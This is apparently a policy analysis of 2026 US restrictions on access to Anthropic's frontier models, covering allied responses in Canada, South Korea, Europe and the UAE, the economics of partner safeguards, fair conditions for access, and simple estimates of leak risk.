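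On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting the supply chains for AI, which it calls "super intelligence". The text, published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines sensitive technologies to include software and knowledge whose theft would give hostile actors a meaningful military advantage. The signatories plan five working groups and support cooperation in enforcing their "respective policies", so each country sets its own. They do not promise one another access to any model. China's foreign ministry objected to closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

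Within a day or so, the US Commerce Department released the chip rule that lists Singapore as a diversion risk. The two decisions don't strictly contradict each other, since a government can be a willing partner and still have a smuggling problem. But a Singaporean minister could fairly question whether the signature had brought any benefit.

The sensible arrangement uses both methods. An agreement between governments would define which conduct is a crime, who investigates it and how quickly the two sides share warnings, while the developer and the partner's cyber agency would decide which organisations and staff can log in. A country without such an agreement could still have the weaker model.

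### Allies prepare for the next cutoff

Two days after the June order, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to learn from the episode and diversify. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he told reporters (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Carney, a former central banker, compared reliance on a few models to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis (The Next Web, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*).

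*The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) compares the June order with Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, when Cameron Kerry was acting commerce secretary. President Obama assured Americans that one programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. His administration later declassified documents and added safeguards, but the European Union's top court has still struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Kerry expects the June order to do similar damage because it also treated foreigners differently from Americans. He notes that by 2026 some 46 countries were already putting public money into about 135 home-grown AI projects.

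South Korea's spending is the most conspicuous. Its national model project, launched in 2025, originally aimed for about 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks* quotes a vice minister as saying that "the gap has widened" since Mythos appeared in April. The government therefore plans to start a separate 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) frontier programme in March 2027. Officials will choose two finalists in the older project in February, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026), and some experts fear the two efforts will duplicate each other.

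Companies in the frontier programme must match the government's investment. About 3.9 trillion won of the public money would buy 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin processors, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). The money would make South Korea less dependent on American models but more dependent on American chips, which Washington also controls. However, chips already in a Korean data centre keep running after a cutoff.

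Korean developers are improving quickly. LG's K-EXAONE 2.5 scored 74.6 on a test of automating office tasks, against 74.9 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (The Korea Times, *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge*, 2026), and LG hopes to have a frontier-level model by January. But Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity professor at Korea University, thinks replacing the leading global models will be extremely difficult. In The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, he advises Seoul to use its strength in chipmaking to become a trusted partner, and expects access to require extremely rigorous security. Harold (2025), in *The Republic of Korea Is a Key Partner for the United States*, had already recommended that both countries tighten security at universities and AI laboratories.

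Europeans disagree about whether to build frontier AI models or focus on using them. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, warns that Europe will get "leftovers" if it stops building frontier models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*. Others, including European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, have argued that the gains lie in using such models. By 30 November, von der Leyen was putting more weight on Europe's own supply of AI, warning that reliance on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others", according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. Germany wants to help found at least three European frontier laboratories by 2030.

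The cost is uncertain. ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* cites a trade body's estimate of €115 billion over ten years, compared with the EU's own upper estimate of €18 billion. The trade body mostly represents American companies, which would lose business, so its estimate may be too high.

Washington should worry that customers will turn to Chinese suppliers in the meantime. The German search engine Ecosia replaced Mistral's models with Chinese ones, and its chief executive said the switch halved costs and improved performance, according to DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează*. Some partners that give up on American AI will do the same, and Chinese suppliers will not require them to protect American secrets.

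### Other countries' laws and standards

On 1 July, the day Fable returned, an EU spokesman said the bloc looked forward to talks with Anthropic about Mythos but that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. If the United States made access conditional on sending European users' identity records and prompts to an American company, the condition would have to survive review by the court that struck down the earlier data arrangements. Logs kept in Europe, with European officials reporting alerts, would be easier to defend.

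Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help write the controls so that all apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". Shared standards would stop a customer from seeking out the least strict country. But they are slow to negotiate, and the German Marshall Fund considers existing multilateral export control groups unable to keep pace with AI because they decide by consensus. A smaller group could agree on outcomes, such as closing a stolen account within an hour, and let each country choose how to achieve them.

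### Whether safeguards still pay

A partner might reasonably refuse to spend money on safeguards if it expects to lose access anyway. Suppose that access to a restricted model is worth 100 a year to a country, and that the extra safeguards cost 20:

- If countries with good safeguards keep access 90 per cent of the time and others 30 per cent, the safeguards are worth 60, three times their cost.
- If unrelated quarrels in Washington halve both figures, to 45 and 15 per cent, the safeguards are worth 30 and still pay.
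- If access depends mainly on lobbying and luck, so that careful countries keep it 50 per cent of the time and careless ones 40, the safeguards are worth 10, half their cost.

Treating careful and careless countries alike ruins the bargain, though unpredictability alone does not. The events of 2026 look uncomfortably like the third case, because the June order covered every country, and Britain lost and regained early access without any reported change in its security. Cutoffs also reduce the 100, because a bank will not organise its defences around a model it might suddenly lose.

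A partner would want many safeguards anyway. For example, encrypting subscribers' keys protects a telephone company whether or not it uses Mythos. The discouraging effect applies to the measures an American official would most want to see, which mainly benefit the provider. These include clearing staff to use a foreign company's model and keeping an official on call to suspend accounts.

### What a partner can ask in return

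The Chicago Policy Review article argues that allies need to know what determines the capability they get, when the United States can restrict it, and what protects them from abrupt withdrawal. In return, allies with better access would accept common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, control their users and limit onward transfer. Four requests seem fair:

- **Notice.** A developer must be able to close a stolen account at once, but a policy change can usually wait. Commerce has shown that it can give time. Under the November chip rule, data centres already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to WilmerHale, and shipments already on their way have 30 days to arrive. In June Anthropic had no time at all.
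- **Reasons.** Officials could have given their evidence on SK Telecom in confidence to the South Korean intelligence service, which might have confirmed it or shown that it was wrong.
- **Appeal.** The German Marshall Fund suggests a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over access. Washington is unlikely to accept a binding ruling on its own security. It might accept a deadline for a second review by officials who did not make the original decision.
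- **Protection of the partner's secrets.** A partner's logs may reveal flaws in its power grid, and American agencies have been testing Mythos for espionage as well as defence, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit*. The partner could ask for a written promise that no agency will collect or exploit what its scans reveal. It could not easily check that the promise was kept, so it would do better to hold the logs itself.

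### How long the lead lasts, and where leaks begin

Much of the disagreement is about time. In June, Ferren cited estimates that China's leading models were three to eight months behind the best American ones. By those estimates, Chinese models would match Mythos 5's June capabilities between September 2026 and February 2027. A 30-day government review would use up a third of the time allied defenders have to benefit from a three-month lead, or about an eighth if the lead is eight months.

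Safeguards are still useful when the lead is short, because a partner that builds them will have them for the next model too. But a short lead suggests that restrictions on a particular model should expire once freely available models can do the same things. That point may come early for the less restricted models. The German Marshall Fund noted reports that the best Chinese models could do most of what Fable 5 does, though it thought they were unlikely to match Mythos 5 in the near term. How long the lead lasts also depends on how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. If they rely on it heavily, tighter control of accounts would lengthen the lead. Otherwise, partners would take on the burden of those controls for a small gain.

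People also disagree about where leaks start. Most publicly known cases, such as Linwei Ding's theft from Google and the Discord group's access to Mythos Preview, began with American companies. No one has publicly shown that a partner government leaked a restricted frontier model, but partners have had little access to such models.

Sharing with more organisations would raise the chance of a leak. If each organisation with access has a 1 per cent chance of a serious leak in a year, independently of the others, then 50 organisations have about a 39 per cent chance of at least one. With 200, roughly the size of Glasswing after its June expansion, the chance is about 87 per cent. If better safeguards cut each organisation's chance to 0.1 per cent, 200 organisations would have about an 18 per cent chance, less than half the figure for the original 50.
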